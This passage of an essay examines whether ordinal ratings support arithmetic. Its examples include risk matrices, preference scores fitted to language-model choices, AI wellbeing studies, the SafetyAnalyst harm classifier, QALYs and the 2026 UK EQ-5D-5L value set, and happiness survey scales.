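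Equal steps between severity levels would not be enough to make the product meaningful. An interval scale still lets us add 1 to every severity, which changes the scores of 6 and 7 to 3 × 3 = 9 and 8 × 1 = 8 and flips the order back. Severity also needs a fixed zero, and the likelihood numbers have to be proportional to probabilities. In some cases multiplication is the wrong operation. If each step on both scales stood for a tenfold increase, the ranks would be logarithms and we would have to add them. The totals would be 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 1 = 6, which puts the severe harm first.

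In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) score public support for AI policies by multiplying two average ratings. Members of the public rated each policy's priority from 1 to 3 and their agreement with it from 1 to 7. The last column of the table shows how four of their examples change if the three priority levels are numbered −1, 0 and 1 instead.

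| Policy | Priority | Agreement | Product | Product after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News publishers disclose any use of AI | 2.82 | 7 | 19.74 | 5.74 |
| Schools strengthen digital literacy | 2.75 | 6.56 | 18.04 | 4.92 |
| Social media companies give users more control over newsfeeds | 2.36 | 6.21 | 14.66 | 2.24 |
| Government takes legal action against news organisations that spread fake news | 2.4 | 5.8 | 13.92 | 2.32 |

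The relabelling swaps the bottom two policies. The top two keep their places because each has higher ratings on both questions than every policy below it.

Barnett and colleagues also estimate how much a policy would reduce harm. A language model rates the severity of each of three fictional scenarios from 1 to 5, before and after the policy, and the researchers average the differences. A drop from 5 to 4 therefore counts as much as a drop from 2 to 1.

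The best-known criticism of such methods is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. A risk matrix is a table that sorts dangers by bands of likelihood and severity. Cox showed that it can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating, even when the underlying numbers are sound. For example, suppose a matrix counts a chance of at least 10 percent as likely and a loss of at least 100 working hours as severe. An 11 percent chance of losing 110 hours is then both likely and severe, while a 9 percent chance of losing 900 hours is only severe. The expected losses are about 12 hours and 81 hours, so the matrix rates the smaller risk higher. Cox also found that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when more likely dangers tend to be less severe.

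People usually defend a risk matrix as a rough screen for deciding which dangers deserve a closer look. Barnett and colleagues similarly describe their results as a possible starting point for deliberation. This defence is reasonable for dangers that rate high on both severity and likelihood, since they rank near the top under most labels. It is weak for comparing severe but unlikely dangers with mild but likely ones, because their order depends on the labels. A screen could pass all such cases on for closer study without ranking them.

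### Scores fitted to pairwise choices

A researcher can also ask a language model which of two outcomes is better, repeat the question for many pairs, and look for scores that predict the answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the judge picks outcome i over outcome j is

P(i over j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

where s is an outcome's score. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by exp(c), which cancels out. No prediction changes, so no amount of data on such choices can show where the zero belongs. A negative score is therefore no sign of harm.

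This formula has a basis in how language models work. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a model that has to answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word) exactly follows the conditional logit rule, which extends the formula to any number of options. The model computes a number for each possible answer and converts the numbers into probabilities. However, two numbers with the right difference can reproduce the probabilities of any single choice between two outcomes. The numbers are scores for the outcomes only if each outcome keeps the same number, apart from a constant added to both, whatever the alternative is. The paper therefore includes diagnostics to check how stable the scores are.

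*Utility Engineering* (2025) instead uses a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the judge's valuation of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with its own mean and spread, and that the judge picks whichever outcome it values more at that moment. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the predictions unchanged, as does multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number. So if valuations do follow these bell curves, the means form an interval scale. The paper found that larger models choose more consistently and that such scores describe their choices better.

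A model may answer one type of question consistently and still be inconsistent across several types. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that a single utility in dollars can't account for a language model's answers to several types of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The paper also notes that even a model whose answers fit a single utility could misjudge what the person whose preferences it is estimating actually prefers.

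### Where fitted scores get their spacing

Both kinds of fitted score base the gap between two outcomes on how consistently the judge picks one over the other. If the judge always picked the better outcome, the data would show only the order of the outcomes, and the fitting program would push their scores apart without limit. A pair that the judge splits 60 to 40 gets a small gap, and a pair that it splits 99 to 1 gets a larger one. The assumed noise curve determines how much larger.

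Suppose a language model chooses outcome b over outcome a 99 percent of the time, and outcome c over outcome b 60 percent of the time. The bell-curve row below assumes equal spreads.

| Noise curve | Gap from a to b | Gap from b to c | Ten gaps from b to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 4.60 | 0.41 | 4.05 |
| Bell curve | 2.33 | 0.25 | 2.53 |

Suppose eleven people are at b, and an action would move ten of them up to c and one down to a. If the scores measured welfare and a point counted the same for everyone, the action would do more harm than good under Bradley–Terry (a gain of 4.05 against a loss of 4.60) but more good than harm under the bell curve (2.53 against 2.33). It would take thousands of repeated choices between a and c to tell which curve is right, because Bradley–Terry predicts that the model will pick c 99.3 percent of the time and the bell curve predicts 99.5 percent.

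Even with the right noise curve, the scores would still depend on a larger assumption, that pairs of outcomes a judge confuses equally often are equally far apart in welfare. Fechner made the same assumption when he counted just noticeable differences. A language model might prefer a scratch to a bruise and a bruise to death with the same near-certainty, which would make the two fitted gaps about equal. Comparing the gaps directly would show that the one between a bruise and death is much larger.

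### Looking for a zero

Researchers who fit scores to choices often set the zero by convention. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits a separate set of scores for each language model and subject area, with 136 to 168 outcomes in each set. It then shifts each set so that its average is zero. A negative score means that an outcome is worse than the average of its list, so adding a few disasters to the list would raise the score of every other outcome.

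Choices between bundles of different sizes can fix a zero. If a bundle's value is the sum of its parts' scores, the judge is indifferent to adding an outcome only when that outcome scores zero. Adding a constant c to every score can then change which bundle scores higher, because it raises a bundle of two by 2c and a single outcome by c. As with the toaster and the waffle iron, the method assumes that the parts neither complement nor replace one another.

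The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports a zero point for what it calls the functional wellbeing of language models, a measure that leaves open whether they are conscious. The researchers gave a model two conversation transcripts, formatted as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". The fitted scores run from +2.30 for positive personal reflection to −1.63 for attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. Legal tasks score +0.13 and nonsensical input −0.04. The project also ranks models by the share of their interactions that are not confidently negative. This share would stay the same if the steps on either side of zero were stretched, but it depends on where the zero lies. Moving the zero up by 0.2, for example, would class legal tasks as bad experiences.

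*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews this work and accepts that the models' comparisons of bundles suggest more than ordinal structure. The models also rated conversations one at a time from 1 to 7, where 4 means neither happy nor unhappy. Those ratings correlated with the fitted scores at 0.47 on average across 42 models. The midpoint of 4 is another candidate for a zero, but a correlation can't show that the two zeros coincide, because adding a constant to either measure leaves it unchanged.

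In a further test, models could end a conversation by calling a function. They did so more often when the conversation's fitted score was low, though the strength of this link varied a lot between models. Williams offers another explanation for the link, which is that models may have learned which topics are inappropriate, and this could lead them both to end conversations on those topics and to report that the conversations made them sad. The zero would then mark the line between appropriate and inappropriate requests.

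### Weights learned from safety labels

Li and colleagues' *SafetyAnalyst*, whose severity labels run from Minor to Major, turns its labels into numbers by learning how much each should count. For a given request to a chatbot, language models list the people and groups that a helpful answer might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit each of them, and the effects of each action. The system then computes a harmfulness score:

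H = Σ γ × W(action) × W(likelihood) × W(extent) × W(immediacy)

The sum covers every stakeholder, every action and every effect. Extent is the severity label, and γ contains discounts for benefits and for delayed effects. Benefits enter with a minus sign. The formula has 28 adjustable parameters:

- 16 weights for categories of harmful action, such as defamation or privacy violations
- 5 weights for the likelihood and extent of harms
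- 5 weights for the likelihood and extent of benefits
- 2 discounts, for delayed effects and for benefits

Li and colleagues chose the parameters, all between 0 and 1, that best predicted the labels of 250 harmful and 250 benign requests. The fit uses the function 1/(1 + exp(−H)), which turns H into a probability that the request is harmful. This function is the Bradley–Terry formula with a fixed opponent whose score is zero. The probability is one half at H = 0, so requests above zero count as harmful and requests below it as benign. The safety labels therefore set the zero at the point where a request is equally likely to be labeled harmful or benign. The fit does not require harms and benefits to people to balance at that point.

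The resulting classifier performs well, with an F1 score of 81.2 on a set of public benchmarks. The best other specialised system scored 71.7, and GPT-4 scored 81.6. F1 combines the share of harmful requests a system catches with the share of requests it flags that are actually harmful.

The learned weights would be strange measures of welfare, though. Minor harms count for almost nothing, while Significant, Substantial and Major harms all count equally, so there are effectively two severity levels instead of four. Defamation has the highest weight of any harmful action, ahead of harm to children. A benefit counts for 7.59 percent as much as a harm with comparable labels, so it takes about 13 benefits to offset one harm.

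All of this makes sense if the weights reproduce safety labels. Someone who has to mark a request as harmful or benign may mark it harmful once the possible harm is significant, and then has no way to record that it is worse than that. Li and colleagues interpret the weights as the values of whoever labelled the requests, and suggest that the labelling may have undervalued the benefits of helpful answers.

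Differences in H are also meaningful, because H is fitted as the logarithm of the odds that a request is labeled harmful. Going from H = 2 to H = 4 multiplies those odds by about 7.4. A mildly but obviously harmful request could therefore score higher than one whose harm would be catastrophic but is open to dispute.

Finally, the sum grows with the number of effects that the language models list. In the system's training data, models listed an average of more than 10 stakeholders per request, 3 to 10 actions per stakeholder and 3 to 7 effects per action, with variation between models. At those rates, one request could have 90 effects or 700. Suppose an answer has one harm with a weight of 1 and fourteen benefits with weights of 0.0759. Then H = 1 − 1.06 = −0.06, and the request counts as benign. If the model had listed the same harm as two effects, each with a weight of 1, H would be 2 −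 1.06 = 0.94, and the request would count as harmful. Separate models list the harms and the benefits, so one list can grow without the other.

Li and colleagues caution that adding up harms and benefits will not be enough for safe decisions. Their formula could come closer to measuring welfare if its weights were fitted to comparisons between steps and it had a rule for when two descriptions count as the same effect.

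## Building a scale from trade-offs: evidence from quality-adjusted life years

Health economists find out how bad a state of health is by asking how much life people would give up to avoid it. They express the answers in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer time in worse health that people judge equally good. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on treatments, divides the extra cost of a new treatment by the extra QALYs it brings. QALYs are therefore subtracted, multiplied and averaged like the harm scores of an AI system, and researchers have spent decades examining whether this arithmetic is valid for QALYs.

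NICE prefers to describe adult patients' health with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version offers three levels of severity for each, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible states. A newer version offers five levels, which makes 3,125. The answers describe a state but don't give it a number, so researchers interview members of the public to build a *value set*, which gives every state a value on a scale where 0 is being dead and 1 is full health.

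### Years of life as a yardstick

The usual interview method is the time trade-off. A respondent imagines living in some health state for 10 years and then dying, and compares this with a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that happens at 7 years, the health state gets a value of 7/10 = 0.7. A patient who spends 20 years in that state has 20 × 0.7 = 14 QALYs.

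This procedure compares improvements in health by converting them into time. Suppose ten years in each of four states are worth 5, 6, 8 and 9 years in full health, giving the states values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. On this scale, raising a patient from 0.5 to 0.6 counts as much as raising one from 0.8 to 0.9, because each improvement is worth one more year in full health. The two improvements are equal only if the sixth year in full health is worth as much as the ninth.

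QALY calculations also rely on two broader assumptions:

- Proportional trade-offs: someone who would accept 7 healthy years in place of 10 years in a state would also accept 14 in place of 20, and about eight months in place of one year.
- Independence: the value of a period depends on the person's health during that period, and not on how long it lasts or on what comes before and after it.

A person who could tolerate severe pain for a month but not for 10 years violates both. So does a parent who would give up no time if she had 10 years to live, because her children are small, but would gladly give up 5 years if she had 40.

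Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2009), in *A uniform Time Trade Off method*, looked for one cause of such violations, a preference for having good things sooner. They asked 109 members of the public in South Yorkshire to compare headaches that differed in length and in when they occurred. Sixty-eight people gave answers that contradicted one another. Among the 40 who were consistent, the most common result was a rate of time preference above 10 percent, found in 12 people. Devlin and colleagues concluded that their questions were too hard or too unclear, so the results are weak evidence about how people value time, and they don't support the idea that all years count equally.

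A preference of that size would make time trade-off values too low. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, 7 healthy years are worth 79 percent as much as 10 healthy years. A respondent with this preference who accepts 7 healthy years in place of 10 years in the state therefore values the state at about 0.79, but the time trade-off records 0.7.

The *standard gamble* avoids this problem by keeping the length of life out of the comparison. It is the health version of the gambles that von Neumann and Morgenstern used. The respondent chooses between 10 years in the state for certain and a treatment that gives 10 years in full health with probability p and immediate death otherwise. The value of the state is the p at which she is indifferent between the two. The impatient respondent would name a probability of about 0.79 if she judged each option only by its average value.

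Standard gambles usually give health states higher values than time trade-offs do. This may be because respondents are impatient or because they are cautious about risking immediate death. We cannot tell from this difference alone which method measures welfare more accurately, since time trade-offs treat all years as equal and gambles also reflect respondents' attitudes to risk.

### States judged worse than dead

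Some respondents would rather die at once than spend 10 years in a very bad state. No number of healthy years, however small, is then equal to the 10 years in the state, so the ordinary question has no answer. The Measurement and Valuation of Health study, which produced the UK's original value set from interviews in 1993, switched to a different question for these states. Respondents compared immediate death with a life of 10 − x years in the state followed by x years in full health. If they are indifferent, the good and bad years cancel out:

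(10 − x) × v + x × 1 = 0, so v = −x/(10 − x)

Someone who needs 4 healthy years to make up for 6 bad ones therefore gives the state a value of −4/6 = −0.67. The values become extreme as x approaches 10, because the numerator grows while the denominator shrinks. Respondents could trade time in units of three months, so x could be at most 9.75, which gives a lowest possible value of −9.75/0.25 = −39. As Devlin and colleagues point out, this limit depends on the seemingly innocuous choice of time unit. It would have been −9 with whole years and −119 with months.

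A few such answers can dominate an average. If 39 people value a state at 0.5 and one person values it at −39, the mean is −0.49, well below death, even though 39 of the 40 people value the state above death.

Researchers dealt with this by replacing −x/(10 − x) with −x/10, which cannot fall below −1. *The transformation of utilities for health states worse than death* (Lamers, 2007) compares this method, called monotonic transformation, with two others. Truncation raises every value below −1 to −1, and linear transformation divides every negative value by 39, the size of the lowest possible value here. The table gives the results for five answers.

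| Healthy years needed (x) | Original value | Truncation | Monotonic (−x/10) | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.006 |
| 4 | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.4 | −0.017 |
| 6 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.038 |
| 8 | −4 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.103 |
| 9.75 | −39 | −1 | −0.975 | −1 |

Replacing the original values with −x/10 keeps the states in order but changes the steps between them. On the original scale, the improvement from −4 to −1.5 is six times as large as the improvement from −0.67 to −0.25. After the replacement, both improvements are 0.2. Truncation doesn't keep the order, since it gives the last three answers the same value. The linear method preserves the relative sizes of steps below zero but shrinks them all by a factor of 39 relative to steps above zero.

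All three methods change the negative values but leave the positive ones unchanged, so none of them is an admissible transformation of an interval scale. Using one of them can change a decision. Suppose one treatment lifts a patient from −4 to −1.5 for a year and another lifts a patient from 0.1 to 0.8. The first treatment gains more on the original scale (2.5 against 0.7) but less on the monotonic one (0.2 against 0.7).

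Lamers applied the three methods to data from 298 Dutch respondents, who had each valued 17 states, and used regression models to estimate values for all the other states. Truncation gave the largest average error and the linear method the smallest. This is only a weak argument for the linear method, because dividing the negative values by a large number also shrinks the errors in predicting them. Lamers concluded that the choice of method is arbitrary and affects the resulting value set, and suggested considering medians. If more than half of the respondents place a state above zero, its median is the same however researchers bound the negative answers. The median also does not reflect how bad the other respondents consider the state.

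The problem affects much of the scale. According to Devlin and colleagues, 32 of the 42 states in the UK interviews had a negative mean before the researchers bounded the values, and nearly a third of all 243 states had a negative value in the final set. NICE treated an improvement from −0.2 to 0 that lasted a year as equal to one from 0 to 0.2, although the numbers on the two sides of zero were no longer on the same scale.

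Devlin and colleagues also doubt that −1 should be the lower limit. In QALY terms, someone who dies at 50 after a life in full health does exactly as well as someone who lives healthily to 51 and then spends a year at −1, or who lives healthily to 52 and then spends a year at −2. Values such as −2 therefore make sense, and people who have been tortured may have experienced them.

### Adding healthy years at the start

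A method that Robinson and Spencer described in 2006 uses a single question for all states. It adds a *lead time*, a period in full health before the state begins. A respondent might compare x years in full health with 10 years in full health followed by 10 years in the state. At the point of indifference,

10 + 10v = x, so v = (x − 10)/10

If x is 13, the state is worth 0.3. If x is 6, the respondent would give up 4 of the healthy years to avoid the state that follows them, and the state is worth −0.4. The lowest possible answer is x = 0, which gives −1. The denominator is always 10, so the values don't need to be transformed afterwards.

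The floor still depends on the study design, however. It is −1.5 with a 15-year lead time before 10 years in the state, and −5 with a 5-year lead time before one year in the state. Devlin and colleagues used a 15-year lead time in their South Yorkshire interviews, and 16 of the 109 respondents still gave up the entire lead time to avoid the worst EQ-5D state. The interviewers then asked these people whether they would prefer immediate death to 20 healthy years followed by 5 years in the state. They recorded a value of −4 for anyone who said yes and −1.5 for anyone who said no. If all 16 had said yes, recording −4 instead of −1.5 for them would have lowered the average by 0.37.

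Some of these respondents may have meant that the state is terrible, without having any quantity in mind. If they think no number of healthy years could make up for time in that state, their answers violate the Archimedean condition, and no lead time, however long, would produce a value from them.

The method also assumes independence, meaning that 10 healthy years do not change how a person values the bad years that follow. If the lead time affected only states worse than dead, the positive values should have been similar to those from the older study. For four of the ten states, the distribution of positive values differed significantly between the studies, and the average positive value was higher with the lead time. This is only a hint that independence fails, because the two samples came from different populations some 15 years apart.

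A more troubling result is that even the order of health states can depend on how people are asked to compare them. Before the time trade-offs, Devlin and colleagues had the same respondents rank cards showing the health states and "dead". Nearly everyone put "dead" at the bottom, and on average even the worst state ranked above it. In the time trade-offs, many of them then gave up healthy years in ways that implied some states were worse than dead. They may have ranked by gut feeling, or thought of death as the last stage of getting sicker. Whatever the reason, the two tasks place some states on opposite sides of "dead", so no single ordinal scale can represent both sets of answers.

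### The 2026 UK value set

Until 2026, NICE relied on values from the 1993 interviews. Researchers proposed a set of values for the five-level questionnaire in England in 2018, but NICE did not recommend it after independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the modelling. Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, report the set that replaced the 1993 values. They interviewed 1,200 adults across the four nations of the UK, nearly all by video. The interviews covered 102 of the 3,125 states, and each person valued ten, according to a summary by ISPOR, a professional society for health economics (*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*).

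The interviewers used a composite method, which combines the ordinary time trade-off for states better than dead with a lead-time question for states worse than dead. Respondents could flag answers they would reconsider, and Rowen and colleagues excluded these before fitting a Tobit model, a type of regression that can account for true values below the lowest possible answer.

The end points of the two sets are similar, with the worst state valued at −0.567 in the new set and −0.594 in the old, but the values in between differ greatly. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Alava and Wailoo, 2026) reports an average value across all states of 0.322 in the new set and 0.137 in the old. The difference arises partly because the old set subtracted an extra 0.269 from the value of any state with at least one extreme problem, which applied to 211 of the 243 states. A treatment that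 removed a patient's last extreme problem therefore raised the value of their state by at least 0.269.

NICE confirmed the adoption of the new value set on 27 August 2026, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the ABPI, the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association. In a consultation that spring, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), NICE had justified the change by arguing that the population, healthcare and public awareness of health had all changed since the early 1990s, and that interview methods and statistical models had improved. It planned to use the new values only in evaluations that started after the change, and not to reopen old recommendations for this reason alone, so recommendations based on two different value sets will be in force at the same time.

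### Which treatments gain and which lose

Biz and colleagues estimated the effect of the switch by using the original economic models to recalculate 39 decisions that NICE had published between 2016 and 2024. They replaced the values from the old three-level questionnaire with predicted new values, based on answers from about 50,000 people who had filled in both versions. They changed nothing else in the models.

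| Type of treatment | Decisions | Change in QALYs gained | Change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | up 12.5% on average | down 11.1% on average |
| Other conditions, better quality of life only | 11 | down 37.5% on average | up 61.4% on average |
| Other conditions, longer life as well | 11 | up in 7, down in 4 | down in 7, up in 4 |

The QALY gain rose in every cancer decision, where most of the benefit typically comes from longer survival. It fell in every decision about a treatment that improves only quality of life, such as those for migraine, psoriasis, ulcerative colitis and sleep apnoea.

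Switching to a new value set can lower the estimated gain from one treatment and raise the gain from another, as an example with invented values shows. Suppose a treatment moves a patient from a state valued at 0.4 in the old set to one valued at 0.6. In the new set, these states have values of 0.6 and 0.72. Both values are higher, but they are closer together, so the gain from a year of treatment falls by 40 percent, from 0.2 to 0.12. Now suppose another drug gives a patient an extra year of life in the better state. Its gain rises by 20 percent, from 0.6 to 0.72, because the alternative is being dead, which still has a value of 0.

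The switch can therefore reverse a choice. If the quality-of-life drug works for three and a half years, it gains 0.7 QALYs with the old values, more than the 0.6 from the extra year of life. With the new values, it gains 0.42, less than the 0.72 from the extra year. If the drugs cost the same, a health service that can afford only one would now choose the life-extending drug, even though the effects of both drugs are unchanged.

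NICE cautions that the figure for quality-of-life treatments comes from only 11 decisions and may not apply to others. Most of those treatments also had very small QALY gains, so their cost per QALY is sensitive to price. NICE argues that a modest price cut could offset much of the rise, and therefore doesn't expect significant harm to patients' access. The ABPI is less confident, and Lamb reports that its review of 71 appraisals found patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions on them. The ABPI represents companies that have an interest in higher valuations, but the direction of the effect isn't in dispute.

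### Two estimates of one quantity

Every difference between the old and new values is a disagreement about how good some health state is, unlike the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature. Both value sets give 0 to being dead and 1 to full health, so a conversion aw + b from one to the other would need b = 0 and a = 1, which changes nothing. In the invented example, at least one of the values 0.4 and 0.6 for the untreated patient is therefore wrong as an estimate of what people in the UK think today.

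The sets also order some states differently. Biz and colleagues compared the 243 states of the old questionnaire with the corresponding states of the new one and found many pairs that the old and new sets rank in opposite orders, so no order-preserving relabelling could turn one set into the other.

The disagreement has several possible sources, which the data do not separate. Anxiety or depression and usual activities have more relative weight in the new set, which could reflect a real change in what people care about. But the wording of the questionnaire, the treatment of states worse than dead and the statistical model also changed. NICE has good grounds to prefer the newer data and the more careful quality control. Those grounds would be stronger if someone had used the old and new interview methods on the same group of people, because that comparison could show how much of the 37.5 percent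 comes from changed preferences.

Both value sets measure how people trade time against health within one life, and it takes a further argument to decide from this how much one patient's gain should count against another's. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, points to a tension between the new values and surveys about fairness. Interviewers ask respondents what they would give up for their own health, and the answers now favour treatments that extend life. But when researchers ask how the health service should spend its money on people near the end of life, many respondents would rather improve the quality of that life than extend it. These answers are compatible because the first concern the respondent's own health and the second concern how to spend public money on patients.

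### Whether QALYs have the scale they need

Langley, McKenna and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement, modeling and QALYs*, reject QALYs on grounds of measurement theory. Patients describe their health by choosing among ordered levels, such as no problems, some problems and extreme problems, so Langley and colleagues hold that the resulting scores can only be ordinal. Multiplying a score by time requires a ratio scale, which they define as having a true zero with no values below it. EQ-5D values can be negative, so they have no such zero. Langley and colleagues call the multiplication "mathematically impossible" and would abandon 30 years of cost-per-QALY models.

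The argument from ordered levels is mistaken because the levels only describe the state a respondent should imagine, which a paragraph of prose could do as well. The state's value comes from the years of life she would give up to avoid it. If her trade-offs are proportional and independent, a year in a state valued at 0.8 is worth twice as much as a year in one valued at 0.4, whatever kind of scale the questionnaire uses. Luce and Tukey's theory of conjoint measurement covers such trade-offs between two attributes, here health and time, and Langley and colleagues themselves cite it as the proper basis for a scale.

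Negative numbers are no obstacle either. A bank balance can fall below zero, yet a debt of £200 is twice a debt of £100 in any currency. What a ratio scale needs is a zero that nobody may move, and some QALY comparisons don't need even that. Suppose a treatment gives t₁ years at value q₁ and the alternative gives t₀ years at value q₀. Adding a constant b to every value changes the difference between them as follows:

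(q₁ + b)t₁ − (q₀ + b)t₀ = (q₁t₁ − q₀t₀) + b(t₁ − t₀)

If the patient lives equally long with or without treatment, moving the zero of the quality scale doesn't change the treatment's gain, so an interval scale is enough to compare the gains of different treatments for equally long lives. If the treatment extends life by two years, moving the zero by 0.1 changes its gain by 0.2 QALYs. Life-extending treatments therefore need a fixed zero. Time trade-offs provide one by giving no value to time spent dead, though whether dead is the right zero for welfare is a separate question.

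Langley and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that nobody has shown that EQ-5D values have the necessary properties. Lamers describes health utilities as lying on an interval scale, as is common in health economics, but whether they do depends on assumptions about respondents that may well be false. The objection is strongest for the negative values in the old UK set, which researchers had compressed with a formula that preserves only their order. It is weaker for mild states, where respondents answer a single kind of question and nobody transforms the results, although these values can also be distorted if respondents don't value every year equally.

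Langley and colleagues propose instead measuring quality of life separately for each disease, with questionnaires that fit the Rasch model. This model uses a patient's score and a statement's difficulty to predict how likely the patient is to agree with the statement. Its formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with a patient and a statement in place of two outcomes, so the spacing of its scores also depends on how consistently people answer and on the assumed noise curve. Langley and colleagues accept that such scores would form an interval scale at best and could not be multiplied by time. A health service could use them to judge whether a migraine drug helps people with migraine, but it would have no common unit for comparing that benefit with two more years of life for someone with cancer.

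## Treating ratings as equal steps: evidence from wellbeing surveys

In wellbeing surveys, people rate their lives directly instead of making trade-offs. One standard question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10. Researchers usually average the answers, which treats every step on the scale as the same size. Some count the results in WELLBYs (wellbeing-adjusted life years), where one WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. On this measure, raising one person from 2 to 3 for a year does as much good as raising another from 7 to 8. This assumes that the steps are equal and that one person's 6 means the same as another's, which is a separate problem.

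### Reversing a ranking of average happiness

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argued that survey answers can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. Even if everyone uses the answers in the same way, a survey that offers "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy" does not show how far apart these answers are. It also hides differences among people who give the same answer, because "very happy" covers everyone above some threshold, however far above it they are. Bond told Purdue University (2019) that such studies have no way to measure these differences.

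An early draft, Bond and Lang (2016), *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, has an example with two groups, P and Q.

| Answer | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Q looks happier, since more of its people chose the top answer and fewer chose the bottom one. To estimate averages, researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. If the thresholds between the three answers lie at 0 and 1, the curves that fit the table have averages of 0.50 for P and 0.60 for Q. But Q's curve is also wider, with a standard deviation of 0.68 compared with 0.59 for P, so the least happy 13 percent of Q are less happy than the least happy 13 percent of P.

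Now suppose we stretch the low end of the scale by replacing every level of happiness h with −exp(−ch), where a larger c stretches it more. This keeps everyone in the same order. A group with average μ and standard deviation σ on the old scale has this average on the new one:

−exp(−cμ + c²σ²/2)

For any c above about 1.75, P has the higher average, even though nobody has changed their answer. If the happier group had the narrower curve, stretching the high end instead would reverse the ranking. Bond and Lang regard values of c up to 2 as plausible because happiness would then be no more skewed than income. The comparison with income shows that real economic quantities can be this skewed, but it is not evidence that happiness is.

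We could rank one group as happier than another without assuming any shape for the curves, but only under three strict conditions. Nobody in the happier group could give the lowest answer, nobody in the other group could give the highest, and the share of the happier group giving the highest answer would have to be at least as large as the share of the other group giving the middle one. The online appendix to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2018) checked nine well-known findings, and none of them met these conditions.

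The ranking of countries can depend heavily on the stretching. With bell curves, the five happiest of 57 countries were Mexico, Trinidad and Tobago, Great Britain, Ghana and Colombia. When Bond and Lang stretched the low end with c = 2, the top five became New Zealand, Sweden, Canada, Norway and Great Britain, and Ghana fell to 55th. When they stretched the high end by the same amount, Ghana came first. The finding that married people are happier than people who never married held under every stretch they considered plausible.

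### Checking every cut of the scale

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, found a simple test for whether new labels can reverse a result. Suppose that people who give the same answer are equally happy on average in both groups, so that only the sizes of the steps are in doubt. Each step between neighbouring answers is a cut that divides people into those above it and those below it. The difference between two groups' averages is then

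Σ (size of step k) × (difference in the share of people above cut k)

Because every step has a positive size, no relabelling can change which group is ahead if one group has the larger share of people above every cut. If each group is ahead at some cut, widening the right steps will reverse the ranking. The same holds for the effect of a variable such as income. If a researcher runs one regression for each cut and the effect has the same sign in all of them, no relabelling can change the sign of the overall effect.

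In the table above, Q is ahead of P at both cuts. Q has 81 percent of people above the lower cut and 28 percent above the upper one, while P has 80 and 20 percent. No labels for the three answers can therefore put P ahead, so the reversal comes entirely from differences within the answers. The comparison of actions A (3, 3, 3) and B (1, 2, 5) fails the test because A is ahead at the two lower cuts and B at the two upper ones. That is why a higher label for the top step put B ahead.

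The Easterlin paradox, the observation that rising national income does not seem to make a country happier, is a real case that fails the test. In American surveys from 1973 to 2006, the shares of people who were "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell as income per person grew, so the two cuts have opposite signs. Kaiser and Vendrik calculated that average happiness would have risen with income if the lower step was more than 2.11 times as large as the upper one. That ratio does not seem absurd, though even the most extreme labels would not have made the rise statistically significant. Bond and Lang found a significant rise in the same data because their method lets happiness vary among people who give the same answer.

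Kaiser and Vendrik call a reversal highly speculative when relabelling alone cannot produce it and it depends on such hidden differences. Some evidence suggests that these differences matter little for life satisfaction. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) measured life satisfaction both with separate answer options and on a continuous scale, and got nearly identical regression results. However, three broad options leave more room for hidden differences than eleven narrow ones.

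### How unequal the steps are

The test at every cut allows any labels that keep the order, including labels that squeeze 0 to 9 together and put 10 far away. Hardly anyone uses a scale like that, so Kaiser and Lepinteur set out to measure how unequal the steps are in practice. They write each step as a share of the whole range and define the non-linearity cost

C = (standard deviation of the steps) / (largest possible standard deviation)

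K answers have K − 1 steps between them, and the standard deviation of those steps is largest, at √(K − 2)/(K − 1), when a single step covers the whole range. C is therefore 1 in that case and 0 when all steps are equal. For example, the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 have steps of 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 5/8. The standard deviation of these steps is 0.217 and the maximum for five answers is 0.433, so C is 0.5. C doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so the labels 1, 6, 7, 8, 9 also have a C of 0.5.

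In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 578 adults in the US and 549 in the UK through the online panel Prolific. The respondents first rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then saw a line with a slider for each possible answer and moved the sliders until the distances between them matched how they had understood the scale. The two end points were fixed, and the other sliders started at random positions so that the screen did not suggest equal spacing. Before starting this task, respondents had to show they understood it by reproducing a given pattern with unequal steps, and they had to spend at least a minute on the task itself.

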